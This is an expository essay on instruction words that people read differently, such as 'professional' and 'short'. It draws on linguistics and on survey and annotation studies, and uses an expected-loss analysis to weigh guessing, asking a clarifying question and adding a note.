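# What an AI assistant should do when a key word in an instruction means different things to different people

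## Instruction words that people read differently

Most instructions to AI assistants are in everyday language. People ask for a short summary, a balanced overview or a professional email, and the assistant has to write something that fits the adjective. Usually nobody notices a difficulty, but some adjectives cause one because competent speakers who read the same text disagree about whether the adjective fits it.

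Take a user who pastes in a hasty draft ("Hey Dana, sorry to bug you again!! We still don't have the Q3 numbers and kind of need them by Friday") and asks an assistant to make it professional. At least three readings are open to the assistant, each with its own output:

- Formal in register: "Dear Ms Reyes, I am writing to enquire whether the third-quarter figures might be available by Friday."
- Brief and direct: "Dana, please send the Q3 figures by Friday."
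- Polished but warm: "Hi Dana, I hope the launch went well. Could you send over the Q3 figures by Friday? It would be a real help."

Two users have a sense difference when they use the same word but have different qualities in mind. For example, one user who asks for "professional" writing may want it to be formal and find a brief version rude, while another may want it to be brief and find the formal version pompous and not professional at all.

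"Short" creates a simpler disagreement, one of degree. Two users who each ask for a short summary of a forty-page report both have length in mind, but one may want a sixty-word paragraph and the other a page of about three hundred words.

Words like these are divergent terms, meaning instruction words that competent users understand differently. A reading is a specific interpretation of such a word, precise enough to determine which outputs satisfy it. A misreading happens when the assistant acts on a reading that is not the user's. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, used nearly the same criterion in a study of how people interpret descriptions of school essays, such as "the ideas should be well argued". Two coders sorted the answers of 62 participants, grouping answers together when they would pick out the same essays. The coders' counts of readings differed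 by at most one for 70% of the descriptions, but their groupings matched poorly, scoring 0.24 on an index where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance-level agreement. It therefore seems safe to say that a description has several readings, though it is much harder to say where the boundaries between them lie. The three readings of "professional" are likewise a convenient simplification.

Two users who read a word differently may both be using it correctly, since people apply even plain nouns differently. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021) recount in *Avoiding Conflict* that the linguist Labov varied the width, depth, contents and handles of vessels and found that people differed widely over which ones to call cups, mugs, bowls or vases.

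### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing details

"Bank" is an ordinary lexical ambiguity: the word has two meanings, and nearly every speaker of English knows both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) describes several tests for this. One test is whether a sentence that looks like a contradiction can be true. "That bank isn't a bank" can be true of a riverbank. "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" is always a contradiction, even though aunts come from either side of the family, so "aunt" has a single meaning that covers two kinds of people. Another test applies a word to two things at once. "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds odd because "light" has a different meaning for each. "Ana's email and Ben's email are both professional" sounds fine even if Ana's is ceremonious and Ben's is two lines long, which puts "professional" closer to "aunt" than to "bank".

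These tests, which linguists trace to Zwicky and Sadock's *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them*, examine what a single speaker knows, but the trouble with a divergent term is that speakers differ from each other. A more useful test for an assistant is whether supplying context removes the disagreement. Two people who are told that a bank has ducks on it will agree about which kind of bank it is, but two colleagues who know everything about Dana, the firm and the figures may still send different emails.

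A word is vague when it has no sharp boundary, so that even one person hesitates over some cases. *Lexical ambiguity*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, uses the price of wine as an example. Most people would call a two-dollar bottle cheap and a five-hundred-dollar bottle expensive, but a fifty-dollar bottle is harder to place. Similarly, a user who is shown longer and longer summaries will at some point hesitate to call one short. If she is sure that a 200-word summary is short and a colleague is just as sure that it isn't, the two have a degree difference. "Short" is vague and also means different lengths to different people, and the same is probably true of most words of degree.

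An instruction is underspecified when its meaning is clear but it leaves out a detail. "Tell Dana about the meeting," for example, leaves out the date. The test is to ask the user whether she left something out. She will agree that the date is missing, and adding it doesn't change anyone's idea of a meeting. By contrast, the user who asked for a professional email does not think she left anything out.

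Some ambiguity is factual. "The Giants roster" may mean the New York football team or the San Francisco baseball team. *Tree of Clarifications* (2023), a paper on answering ambiguous questions, has a similar example, "Who's won the most world series in baseball?". If the question is about players, the answer is Yogi Berra, with ten. An ambiguity is factual if a record can settle the answer once the reading is fixed. "Professional" is different, because even if it is taken to mean polished but warm, someone still has to judge whether the email is warm enough. Users also react differently to a wrong guess. A football fan who receives the baseball roster will concede that those are the Giants too, whereas a user who wanted a brief email may refuse to call a formal one professional.

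These categories are not always easy to separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that the tests for ambiguity give no firm answers, and its example "I ordered filet mignon" shows why. The sentence does not specify whether the meat is cooked or raw, which looks like a missing detail, but a restaurant diner who was served it raw would protest that he had not meant that. Holter and colleagues also accept that ambiguity, vagueness, underspecification and subjectivity overlap.

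Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, draw a coarser distinction that matters more for what a model should do. An ambiguous input lacks information that a reader needs in order to judge it. A polyphonic input has a clear meaning on which people hold several valid perspectives. For example, everyone understands "I hate boomers", but people disagree about whether it is hate speech. They want a model to identify the possible interpretations of an ambiguous input and capture the range of perspectives on a polyphonic one, and they note that one input can need both. A divergent term such as "professional" has features of both. It is polyphonic across a population, but one person gave the instruction and the result usually has to satisfy her, so the assistant also lacks information about her.

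### Differences of degree and of sense

Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, made the distinction between degree and sense precise enough to compute with. They worked on film recommendation, where viewers attach tags such as "violent" or "funny" to films. A recommender learns from viewers' ratings to represent every film as a list of numbers, that is, as a point in a space. The researchers then look for a direction in this space along which films become steadily more violent. A film's position along the direction is its score for the tag. With a degree difference, tag *g* applies to item *i* for user *u* only if

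score(*g*, *i*) ≥ threshold(*g*, *u*).

Only the right-hand side depends on the user. Everyone shares the same scores, so people agree on which of two films is more violent and disagree only about what the researchers call "how violent is violent".

The word "short" fits this pattern. Two users may both judge a summary's length by its word count but set different thresholds. If one wants at most 60 words and the other would accept a page of 300, a 150-word summary is short enough only for the second. The assistant can correct this kind of misreading by adjusting one number, the threshold. Göpfert and colleagues suggest finding it with a loose binary search, asking questions such as whether the user considers a given film violent, but they left testing the idea to later work.

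When people use a word in different senses, the score depends on the user, as the threshold does. One viewer uses "funny" to mean slapstick and another uses it to mean dry political satire, so they rank the same films in different orders. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because a threshold always accepts the top of one fixed ranking. Suppose an assistant takes "professional" to mean formal and scores the emails to Dana on formality, giving the formal one 9, the warm one 5 and the brief one 2. The user wants the brief email and rejects the formal one, but any threshold low enough to accept a score of 2 also accepts a score of 9. If she replies "more professional, please", the assistant adds formality and moves further from what she wants.

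Göpfert and colleagues simulated how much this can matter, using artificial ratings and tags for 25,000 users and 10,000 items. When users differed only in their thresholds, a single direction, fitted to each user's own comparisons, put about 96% of tagged and untagged pairs in the right order. When the researchers gave one tag three senses and assigned each user to one of them, a single direction ordered only about 62% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They then sorted users into groups, fitted a direction to each group, moved each user to the group whose direction best explained her tagging, and repeated the process. Accuracy rose to 92%. The sorting made no difference for tags that everyone used alike, so the method did not seem to produce false senses.

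The researchers introduced the three senses themselves, so the result measures the loss from ignoring sense differences but not how common those differences are. The model also assigns each user exactly one sense per tag. That is doubtful for "professional", which the same person may interpret differently when writing to a client than when writing to a colleague.

Comparing two outputs can show whether users disagree about where a word's threshold lies or about how to assess the quality it describes. Kennedy (2012), in *Two Kinds of Subjectivity*, concludes that subjectivity has these two sources, based on adjectives such as "tall" and "tasty". People can disagree about whether someone is tall or a dish is tasty without either being wrong. But if Anna says that Carla is taller than David and Beatrice denies it, one of them is mistaken, whereas neither need be if they disagree about whether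 the tripe is tastier than the haggis. "Long" belongs with "tall", since Kennedy and Xiang, in *Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention*, describe it as depending on a threshold that varies with context and is generally uncertain. Users who disagree about whether a summary is short will agree on which of two is shorter, but users who disagree about whether an email is professional may also disagree about which of two is more professional.

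The test does not classify every word clearly. In an experiment on comparatives, Solt found three groups of adjectives: objective, subjective and mixed. Solt attributes disagreements about how to order things to two causes. Some adjectives depend on a judge, and some combine several dimensions. "Professional" plausibly does both. Two users could agree on how formal, brief and warm each email is and still rank the emails differently because they weigh those qualities differently.

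Even "short" can have different senses. Kennedy imagines a traveller who flies coach from Chicago to Tokyo and first class from Chicago to Hong Kong. Because of the difference in comfort, she insists that the Tokyo flight is longer, though it takes over two hours less. Similarly, a user who asks for a short report may mean one that reads quickly. Unlike a user who counts words, she can consider a 300-word list shorter than a dense 200-word paragraph.

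### Whether any reading is correct

In what philosophers call a faultless disagreement, one person believes something, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. Kölbel, who defines the term this way in *Faultless Disagreement*, gives the example of two people who know the work of Matisse and Picasso well and disagree about which is the better painter.

There is a short argument that two people cannot disagree about whether Matisse is better without one of them being mistaken. Either he is better or he isn't, so one of them believes something untrue. Some philosophers accept this argument and say that one party is wrong even if nobody can ever find out which. Others say that the two do not really disagree, since each is only reporting a preference. Lasersohn (2005), in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, objects that people plainly do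 contradict each other about taste, as Mary does when John says the chili is tasty and she answers "No, it's not". On his account, they dispute the same claim, which can be true relative to John and false relative to Mary.

An assistant can ignore most of this, because a user who says "make it professional" is not asserting anything, and so the puzzle about truth does not arise in that form. *The nature of disagreement* (2021), a paper in *Synthese*, models disputes about taste as a clash between preferences. That model applies easily to instructions, since no single email to Dana would please all three users, even though none of them has misunderstood the word.

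Lasersohn points out that a survey would not convince Mary that a roller coaster she hated was fun. Similarly, most people read "professional" as formal, which may be a good reason to guess formal, but it does not make the user who meant brief wrong. Kölbel says that only some disputes about taste are faultless. A man who prefers one film star's looks because he has forgotten what the other looked like has made an ordinary mistake, and a user who rejects an email after skimming it may have made one too.

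Sometimes a standard outside the user settles what a word means. In Kennedy's example, an airline clerk says "the airline considers this bag heavy" and charges a fee. The weight allowance decides whether the bag is heavy, whatever the passenger thinks. Workplaces have similar standards. If a newspaper's style guide caps short items at 120 words, an editor there who asks for a short item wants at most 120 words. But the cap applies only when she means to invoke it, and she doesn't when she asks for a short condolence note. A reasonable test is whether she would defer to the standard on hearing of it. If she would, the word no longer means different things to different people in that setting, and the assistant is only missing a fact, the word limit in the style guide.

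Expert definitions work the same way where experts have a common measure. In another of Kennedy's examples, two food scientists who disagree about which cake is heavier can trace the error to a faulty measurement, while two food critics who disagree about how heavy the cakes feel to eat may both be right. Kabbach and Herbelot cite the "division of linguistic labor", the idea that some speakers know certain words far better than others because of their expertise. However, *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) found that experts evaluating business proposals applied different but reasonable standards, to the point that a single stable expert standard may not exist. Judging whether something is "professional" or "balanced" seems much more like evaluating a business proposal than weighing a cake.

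### Users who have no settled reading

Users may often have no settled meaning in mind for a word, in which case the assistant has no intended meaning to misread. Holter and colleagues observe that people may be unable to say in advance what they mean, may discover the distinctions that matter only after seeing their description applied, and may change their minds in the process. Their example is "originality" in an essay, which could mean novel ideas, an unusual style or an unusual structure. A teacher who asks for the most original essays may never have had to choose among these meanings.

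The user with the email to Dana could be in the same position. She finds the formal version stiff and the brief one curt, and settles on the warm one. She may have wanted warmth from the start without being able to put it into words, or she may have formed the preference by comparing the versions. The conversation would look the same either way, but if she is forming the preference as she goes, what the assistant shows her first may affect which version she chooses. Holter and colleagues raise a related worry that heavy guidance from a system can steer users toward particular dimensions.

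Further remarks don't always make an instruction clearer. In the same study, participants read scripted dialogues and rated, from 1 to 5, how many interpretations a description still allowed. When a speaker clarified the description and later contradicted the clarification, the average rating fell from 3.02 to 2.00, then rose to 3.53. The participants were judging other people's words, so this is evidence about how clear an instruction looks to someone who didn't write it, which is roughly the assistant's position. When a user hasn't settled on a meaning, the fairest test of the result is probably whether it matches the version she would endorse after seeing the alternatives.

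### Four policies

When people read an instruction word differently, an assistant can respond in four ways, which it can combine. It can use a population default, a single reading based on how a whole group of users takes the word. It can infer what this user means from the task, the conversation or her past behaviour. It can ask her what she means before it does the work. Or it can show her the choice, either by acting on one reading and telling her which, or by presenting several.

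## How much people differ, and how it is measured

Some instructions mean the same thing to nearly everyone, and an assistant needs none of these policies for them. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), five annotators judged six ways of asking for an exact number of words. For each wording, at least 90% of their judgments were that it required exactly that number. All five annotators read two of the wordings the same way, but language models' compliance was 12.2 percentage points lower with one than with the other. A model's failure to follow an instruction is therefore poor evidence that people disagree about what it means.

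### Probability words

Differences over words such as "likely" are the easiest to measure, because people can state their reading as a single number. *CAPphrase* (Kucharski, 2026) asked volunteers in an online quiz to give a percentage for each of 19 phrases. *Tidy Tuesday* (Thimons, 2026) calculated the spreads from the answers of 5,174 people. The last column leaves out the lowest and highest tenth of answers.

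| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |

How much people agree varies widely by phrase. Nearly everyone agrees on what "about even" means, while answers for "realistic possibility" span more than half the scale. The median respondent put "realistic possibility" at 60%, though its official British definition is a 40–50% chance, as Kucharski notes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. More than half of the answers were multiples of ten, so a five-point gap between two people may not reflect a real difference in how they understand the phrase.

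Age and country explained very little of the spread. Other things being equal, an American's estimate was about 1.03 times a Briton's. Knowing where a user lived would hardly help an assistant guess what she meant by "likely". But the respondents were mostly well-educated native English speakers, and a more varied group might differ more.

People in the same profession also differ. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one put it at 8 slopes in 100. This may be because some forecasters consider even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche high. Context can evidently shift a word's threshold a long way without making people agree on it. In medicine, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review that drew on 24 studies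 of such estimates, also found high variability both within and between studies.

According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several literature reviews suggest that spreads like these arise mainly because people differ from one another, as each person's own answers are mostly consistent. Other studies dispute how consistent individuals are, partly because people change the number they give depending on how common they think the event is.

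"Possible" is a special case because people's answers formed two clumps, one near 0% and one near 50%, in an older synthesis of 20 human studies. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared 19 language models with that synthesis. The human average was about 37%, a number that probably few people had in mind. Perhaps one group takes "possible" to mean that something can't be ruled out, and the other that there is a fair chance. If so, the groups are using different senses of the word, though the difference looks like one of degree when people can answer only with a number. The models averaged about 51%, close to the upper clump.

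Probability words also have an obvious remedy, which is to print the number beside the word. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested versions of this remedy on 924 people. It can't be used for "professional" because that word doesn't correspond to a number.

### Orderings of films

When no number is available, researchers can ask people to put things in order. Balog, Radlinski and Karatzoglou (2021), in *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation*, did this for 60 descriptions that people had used in real conversations about films, such as "violent" and "predictable". Each crowd worker compared one reference film with usually ten others, all of which the worker had watched. For "violent", for example, the worker sorted the others into less violent than the reference, about as violent, and more violent. The researchers then calculated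 how often workers who had sorted the same pair of films for the same attribute agreed on the order.

Agreement was 96% for "scary", 95% for "violent", 89% for "romantic", 81% for "original" and 77% for "overrated". Two people who ordered films at random would agree about half the time, so 77% is well short of consensus. The researchers counted two workers as agreeing whenever either called the two films about equal, which raises all the figures somewhat. Their scoring methods, which gave every viewer the same ordering, did worse on the attributes with low agreement.

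These percentages say nothing about thresholds, so an attribute can score 95% and still have a large degree difference.

They may also miss some differences in sense. Balog and colleagues, too, give "funny" as an example of a word with several senses, and they were surprised that it scored 95%. The choice of films may explain the score, because the researchers deliberately mixed films that seemed to have a lot of an attribute with films that seemed to have little. A fan of slapstick and a fan of dry satire will both say that either kind of comedy is funnier than a war film, and they disagree only when comparing two comedies.

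### Variants of common nouns

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count how many versions of a word's meaning exist in a population. They recruited 1,799 people and gave each one a target word, either an animal such as "finch" or an American politician. Each person answered 36 questions of the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" People saw every question twice and gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

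The researchers then sorted the people who had been given the same word into groups with similar answers, without fixing the number of groups in advance. Their method, known as a Chinese restaurant process, initially favors few groups. Before the answers are taken into account, the hundredth person has a 1% chance of starting a new group and otherwise joins an existing one, most probably a large one. Differences between people's answers then make more groups likely, because members of the same group are expected to answer alike. The researchers set the expected amount of inconsistency to match the 88%, so that ordinary carelessness would not create extra groups.

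With around 100 people per word, Marti and colleagues found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. To estimate how many groups the sample had missed, they borrowed a formula that ecologists use for counting species. A sample with many groups of one has probably missed others. If a sample contains ten groups, of which four have one member and two have two, the basic version of the formula adds about 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 unseen groups. They used a refined version and concluded that at least ten to thirty variants exist even for common nouns. They estimate that two random people share a variant of an animal word between 14% and 70% of the time, depending on the word.

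A second experiment using a different method gave similar counts. A thousand people answered yes-or-no questions about adjectives, such as whether a finch is smart. Most agreed that seals are slippery, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The researchers acknowledge that people may have differed over what the adjectives mean and not over the animals. That complicates a study of nouns, but it may be the more relevant result for instruction words.

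A variant in this sense is a much finer distinction than a reading. Two people who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale will still point to the same birds at the zoo, and an assistant could satisfy both with the same picture of a penguin. So the study does not imply that "professional" has thirty readings. One of its other figures is hard to interpret. It reports that agreement between people averaged 50% and was as low as 33% for some words, but when a question has only two answers, random pairs of people must agree about half the time or more. The grouping does not depend on this figure.

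The most important finding for assistants is that people expected most others to agree with them even when almost nobody did. On every question, participants guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. Their guesses stayed at around two thirds whether the true share was close to zero or as high as 80%, and rose reliably only above that.

If the same is true of words in instructions, a user who means something unusual by "professional" has no reason to explain it, because she thinks the word is already clear. An assistant can't conclude from her silence that she means what most people mean by it.

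Users also seem to be spelling out less than they used to. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found that the share explicitly stating the requested action fell by 14.9 percentage points. They think users have come to expect the system to work out what they want. The study measured how often prompts state an action, such as "summarise this", not how often they define an adjective, but omitting either leaves the assistant more to infer.

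### Readings of essay descriptions

Holter and colleagues' study of essay descriptions came closer to counting readings in the relevant sense, because its coders grouped answers by which essays each answer would pick out. The researchers call a description soft if it allows many valid interpretations, and they wanted to know whether people can recognise soft descriptions.

Each of the 62 participants wrote one sentence for each of ten descriptions, from a pool of 50, saying how they would interpret or measure it. They learned what softness meant only afterwards, and then rated ten other descriptions for it from 1 to 5. Because more answers produce more distinct readings, the researchers estimated how many readings they would find among nine answers to each description. The correlation between this number and the average softness rating was 0.73, where 1 would mean that both put the descriptions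 in exactly the same order.

The two coders agreed poorly on how to group the answers (Adjusted Rand Index 0.24), partly because it was unclear how much extra detail made an answer a separate reading. One participant took "each claim has some evidence behind it" to mean that facts, statistics, quotes or real-world examples follow each argument, while another would look for examples or facts. The coders treated these as the same reading, but a strict marker might pass an essay under one and fail it under the other. Some answers also combined several readings. The average of the two coders' counts was still fairly reliable, so the study can at least show which descriptions have more readings than others.

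The correlation of 0.73 probably overstates how well people notice soft words in practice. The researchers chose descriptions that ranged from explicit criteria to open-ended qualities, and such a mixture is easier to rank than a set of similar adjectives. Even with this range, participants failed to separate the two levels that the researchers had designed to be softest. The correlation is also for average ratings, and individual ratings agreed only weakly (0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Asking one user whether her instruction is clear may therefore reveal little, which fits what Marti and colleagues found.

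Holter and colleagues also built an automatic estimate of softness, which their system AttriFy uses to decide when to ask for clarification. It has four steps:

1. A language model writes ten short readings of the description, each of which names a procedure for judging an essay. The researchers use a setting that makes the model's output more varied.
2. A second model turns each reading into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.
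3. A formula called the Vendi score converts the similarities among the ten lists into an effective number of distinct readings. It is 1 if all ten are identical and 10 if they have nothing in common.
4. A simple rescaling turns the result into a score from 0 to 100.

Suppose a model produces ten readings of "professional", four about formality, three about brevity and three about warmth. If the readings within each group were identical and the groups had nothing in common, the Vendi score would be 2.97. If eight were about formality and one each about brevity and warmth, the score would be 1.9, because it gives less weight to rare readings. Counting the readings would give ten in both cases.

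Across the 50 descriptions, the estimate correlated with people's average ratings at 0.74. It also followed changes in the ratings, though less closely, when scripted dialogues made a description clearer or more confusing.

However, the readings come from a model rather than from users, so eight of the ten may be about formality even if half of all users want brevity. The method may also be poor at detecting differences of degree. "The summary has at most 60 words" and "the summary has at most 300 words" are very similar, so their embeddings would probably be close together, even though a user who wants the first would reject most summaries that satisfy the second.

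### Hesitation and disagreement

People can give conflicting verdicts because each is unsure or because each is sure of something different. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure, DELTA, that distinguishes these two causes and is designed for policies such as university speech codes. Raters consider concrete cases and say, for each, whether the policy permits it and, separately, whether the policy prohibits it. If a rater says the policy permits the case and doesn't prohibit it, the verdict *x* is 1. The reverse gives 0, and answering yes to both questions or no to both gives 0.5.

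If x̄ is the average verdict on a case, the disagreement about that case is

4x̄(1 − x̄).

The chance that two verdicts drawn at random conflict is 2x̄(1 − x̄), which is never more than one half, and doubling it gives a scale from 0 to 1. The DELTA score of a policy is the average over all the cases. For each case, the disagreement is exactly the sum of two parts:

- **Within-person:** the average of 4*x*(1 − *x*) over the raters, which is above zero only if some raters are undecided.
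- **Between-person:** four times the variance of *x* across the raters, which is above zero only if their verdicts differ.

The same arithmetic works for an instruction word. Suppose four people judge whether the brief email to Dana is professional.

| The four verdicts | x̄ | Disagreement | Within-person | Between-person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
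| 1, 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.625 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The first two groups have the same total, but an assistant would face a different problem with each. In the first, everyone has a definite view, and an assistant that always sends the brief email will fail half of them. In the second, nobody can say whether the email is professional, and the assistant has no differences between users to discover.

Dong and colleagues count both parts as ambiguity. That makes sense for a rule, since a student who can't tell what a speech code forbids has a problem even if everyone else is equally puzzled. But a word with a high within-person part is vague, and it is divergent only if users differ from one another, which only the between-person part measures.

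The division can count hesitation as disagreement between people. A rater whose answers change from day to day may still give two consistent answers on the same day, and so get a verdict of 0 or 1. If every rater did this, DELTA would show only disagreement between people. Asking the same question twice, as Marti and colleagues did, would catch some of these cases.

The between-person part of the variation also doesn't show whether people use the word in different senses or use it in the same sense with different thresholds. To find out, researchers would have to check whether people's verdicts on several cases fit a single ranking of those cases, with people drawing the line at different points.

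Dong and colleagues tested the measure on 20 speech policies and 20 real campus controversies, with 30 American raters per policy, divided evenly among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Because human raters are expensive, they also had a language model simulate the raters. The simulated and human scores had a moderate correlation of 0.48, in a single subject area. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy was worked less well. The researchers then wrote some policies that sounded vague but that their simulated raters would apply alike, and others that sounded precise but that the simulated raters would apply differently. The direct ratings ranked these policies in almost exactly the wrong order, although the researchers had designed them to expose that weakness. If instruction words behave similarly, a model's impression that "professional" sounds clear is weak evidence that people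 agree on what it means.

DELTA scores depend on the choice of cases and raters. If most of the emails in a test were full of insults, nearly everyone would agree about which were professional, and "professional" would seem to have one meaning. Two words' scores are comparable only if the same kinds of people judged both words on the same cases.

### Words that people use in prompts

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how much users differ in what they mean by prompt words such as "concise" or "formal". The closest is *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (2025), which uses 132 phrases for steering a model's output, including "balanced", "brief", "concise" and "formal". It looks for gaps between how people and models understand such words, but how divergent a term is depends on the differences among people.

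Estimates of how much people differ over instruction words therefore rest on analogies with other kinds of language, and each analogy has a weakness. People rarely need to agree on what a finch resembles, but colleagues who email each other every day have some reason to agree on what counts as "professional". Probability words have a ready-made scale, which most instruction words lack. Essay descriptions are probably the closest match because they concern qualities of writing, but a teacher applies the same description to many essays, while a user usually wants one text for one purpose.

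Knowing an instruction's purpose might remove much of the disagreement about what a word in it means. People may give very different answers when asked what "short" means in general, but all write a short text message of about the same length. However, Dong and colleagues cite work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people judged whether one sentence followed from another, and many of their disagreements persisted when they had more context. How much context helps with "professional" or "balanced" is an open question.

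A direct study could give people the same draft and instruction, show them several finished versions, and ask them twice, some days apart, which versions satisfy the instruction. Asking people to judge finished versions seems safer than asking them for definitions. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, researchers adjusted a model to imitate the scores that each of nine experts had given to business proposals. Adding the expert's own stated criteria to a description of the expert's background made the model less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts wrote these criteria after scoring the proposals, so some of what they wrote may have been rationalisation.

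Such a study would also show how willing users are to accept a reading other than their own, which the existing measures mostly leave out. Kucharski's respondents had to give one number, but someone who puts "likely" at 75% may not object to 70%. A user who had the brief email in mind might also be happy to send the warm one. So the share of users whose reading differs from the assistant's is probably larger than the share who would reject its work.

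## When a wrong guess costs more than a question

An assistant that isn't sure which meaning a user intends can guess or ask. A wrong guess wastes her time, but so does an unnecessary question. The better choice depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how bad each mistake would be for her. Decision theory combines these factors in the expected loss, which is the sum of the losses from each possible outcome, each multiplied by its probability.

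### The cost of each option

The calculation needs five quantities:

- *pᵢ* is the probability that the user has reading *i* in mind. These probabilities add up to 1. Without an index, *p* is the probability of the reading that the assistant acts on.
- *M* is the cost of a misreading that the user has to discover for herself. She reads the email, works out what is wrong with it and explains what she wanted, or she gives up and rewrites it.
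- *Q* is the cost of a question, which includes reading it, thinking about it, replying and waiting.
- *N* is the cost of reading a note such as "I've made this formal, but I can make it shorter or friendlier."
- *R* is the cost of repair after such a note. It is usually lower than *M*, because the note lists the alternatives and she only has to pick one.

The expected losses are then:

- Guessing silently: (1 − *p*) × *M*
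- Asking first: *Q*
- Guessing with a note: *N* + (1 − *p*) × *R*

The figure for asking assumes that the user gives a clear answer and that the assistant follows it correctly.

The numbers in this example are invented. In the email to Dana, "professional" has a 0.5 probability of meaning formal, 0.3 of meaning brief and 0.2 of meaning warm. One unit of loss is ten seconds of the user's time. The loss is 10 for a misreading, 3 for a question, 0.5 for a note and 4 for a repair after a note. The table shows the expected loss in this case and in two variations on it.

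| Case | Guess silently | Ask first | Guess with a note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal has probability 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Context raises formal to 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Formal has probability 0.5, and a misreading is irreversible and costs 100 | 50 | 3 | 50.5 |

In the first case the assistant guesses wrong half the time, so it should state its guess in a note. A note is better than a question here because every user spends five seconds reading it, but only the half who wanted something else have to reply. A question would be better if the burden of repair were 6 instead of 4, as it might be for a long report that the user has to read again.

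In the second case, the assistant may have seen that all the earlier emails to Dana were formal. Asking is then the worst option and takes, on average, three times as much of the user's time as guessing. The note saves only slightly more time than it takes to read, and if it took seven seconds to read, it would save no time overall.

With the original figures, guessing silently is best when *p* is above about 0.92, asking is best when *p* is below 0.375, and adding a note is best in between. The most probable of three readings always has a probability of at least one third, so asking is best only in a narrow range. But if the assistant can't add a note, it should ask whenever *p* is below 0.7.

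The example also assumes that all misreadings are equally bad, which is rarely true. A warm email may only mildly annoy a user who wanted a formal or a brief one. If the loss is 4 in either case, acting on the warm reading has an expected loss of (0.5 + 0.3) × 4 = 3.2. Acting on the formal reading still has an expected loss of 5, so the warm reading is the better guess even though it is the least probable. Compromises like this are probably easier to find for "short", because a medium length is never very far from what people want, while an email halfway between very formal and blunt may suit nobody.

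### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much the expected loss falls if the assistant learns something before it acts. Suppose the assistant can only ask or guess silently, and asking adds a loss of 3. In the first case, knowing the user's reading would reduce the expected loss from 5 to 0, so the answer is worth 5 and asking is better. When formal has a probability of 0.9, the same answer is worth only 1, so guessing is better.

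If the assistant can also add a note, its expected loss without asking falls to 2.5 in the first case. An answer would then save only 2.5, which is less than the loss from asking. Anything that makes mistakes easier to correct lowers the value of asking.

Some questions reveal only part of what the assistant needs to know. Suppose again that notes are unavailable, and that the assistant asks, "Would you like it formal?" Half of users say yes and get what they want. The other half say no, and the assistant writes them a brief email, which is wrong for the 20% of all users who wanted a warm one. The question reduces the expected loss from 5 to 2, and this reduction of 3 equals the loss from asking. Asking "Would you like it warm?" would reduce the expected loss by only 2, because 30% of all users would still get a formal email when they wanted a brief one.

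A question isn't worth asking if the answer can't change the output. The assistant would be over-asking if it asked whether the email to Dana should be polite, since all three versions are polite.

### Actions that can't be undone

In the third case, the assistant sends the email instead of drafting it, and the wrong tone offends Dana. Adding a note about the assistant's reading is slightly worse than saying nothing, because the user spends time reading it and can't repair the damage. Here, the assistant would need to be more than 97% sure of its reading to skip the question.

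In the October version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that misreads "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. "Clean up" can mean tidying things or getting rid of them. An assistant that tidies files the user wanted gone can easily delete them later, but it can't easily restore files it deleted by mistake.

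Besides asking what the user means, an assistant can protect against a wrong guess by choosing actions that the user can undo. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and to delete old promotional emails. The assistant offers to show her the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. It still doesn't know which emails she would miss, but she can recover any that she wants back.

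Similarly, the assistant could draft the email to Dana and send it only when the user approves. With the invented numbers, the total is 2.5 plus whatever approval adds, so this is better than asking a question if approval adds less than 0.5. The user also gets to judge the actual words rather than a description of them.

When the assistant only shows its text to the user, a wrong guess about what "professional" or "short" means can usually be undone. But a busy user may forward the text without reading it properly. The harm from the wrong guess could then be closer to 100 than to 10, even though the assistant did nothing irreversible.

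### The assumptions behind the rule

The argument for choosing by expected loss can be set out as follows:

1. The best policy for a request is the one that costs the user least on average.
2. The assistant knows how probable each reading is.
3. The user can say which reading she means.
4. The costs of misreadings, questions and notes fit on one scale, which is the same for every user.
5. The assistant can judge each task on its own.
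6. Therefore, the assistant should work out the expected loss of each policy for the task at hand and choose the lowest.

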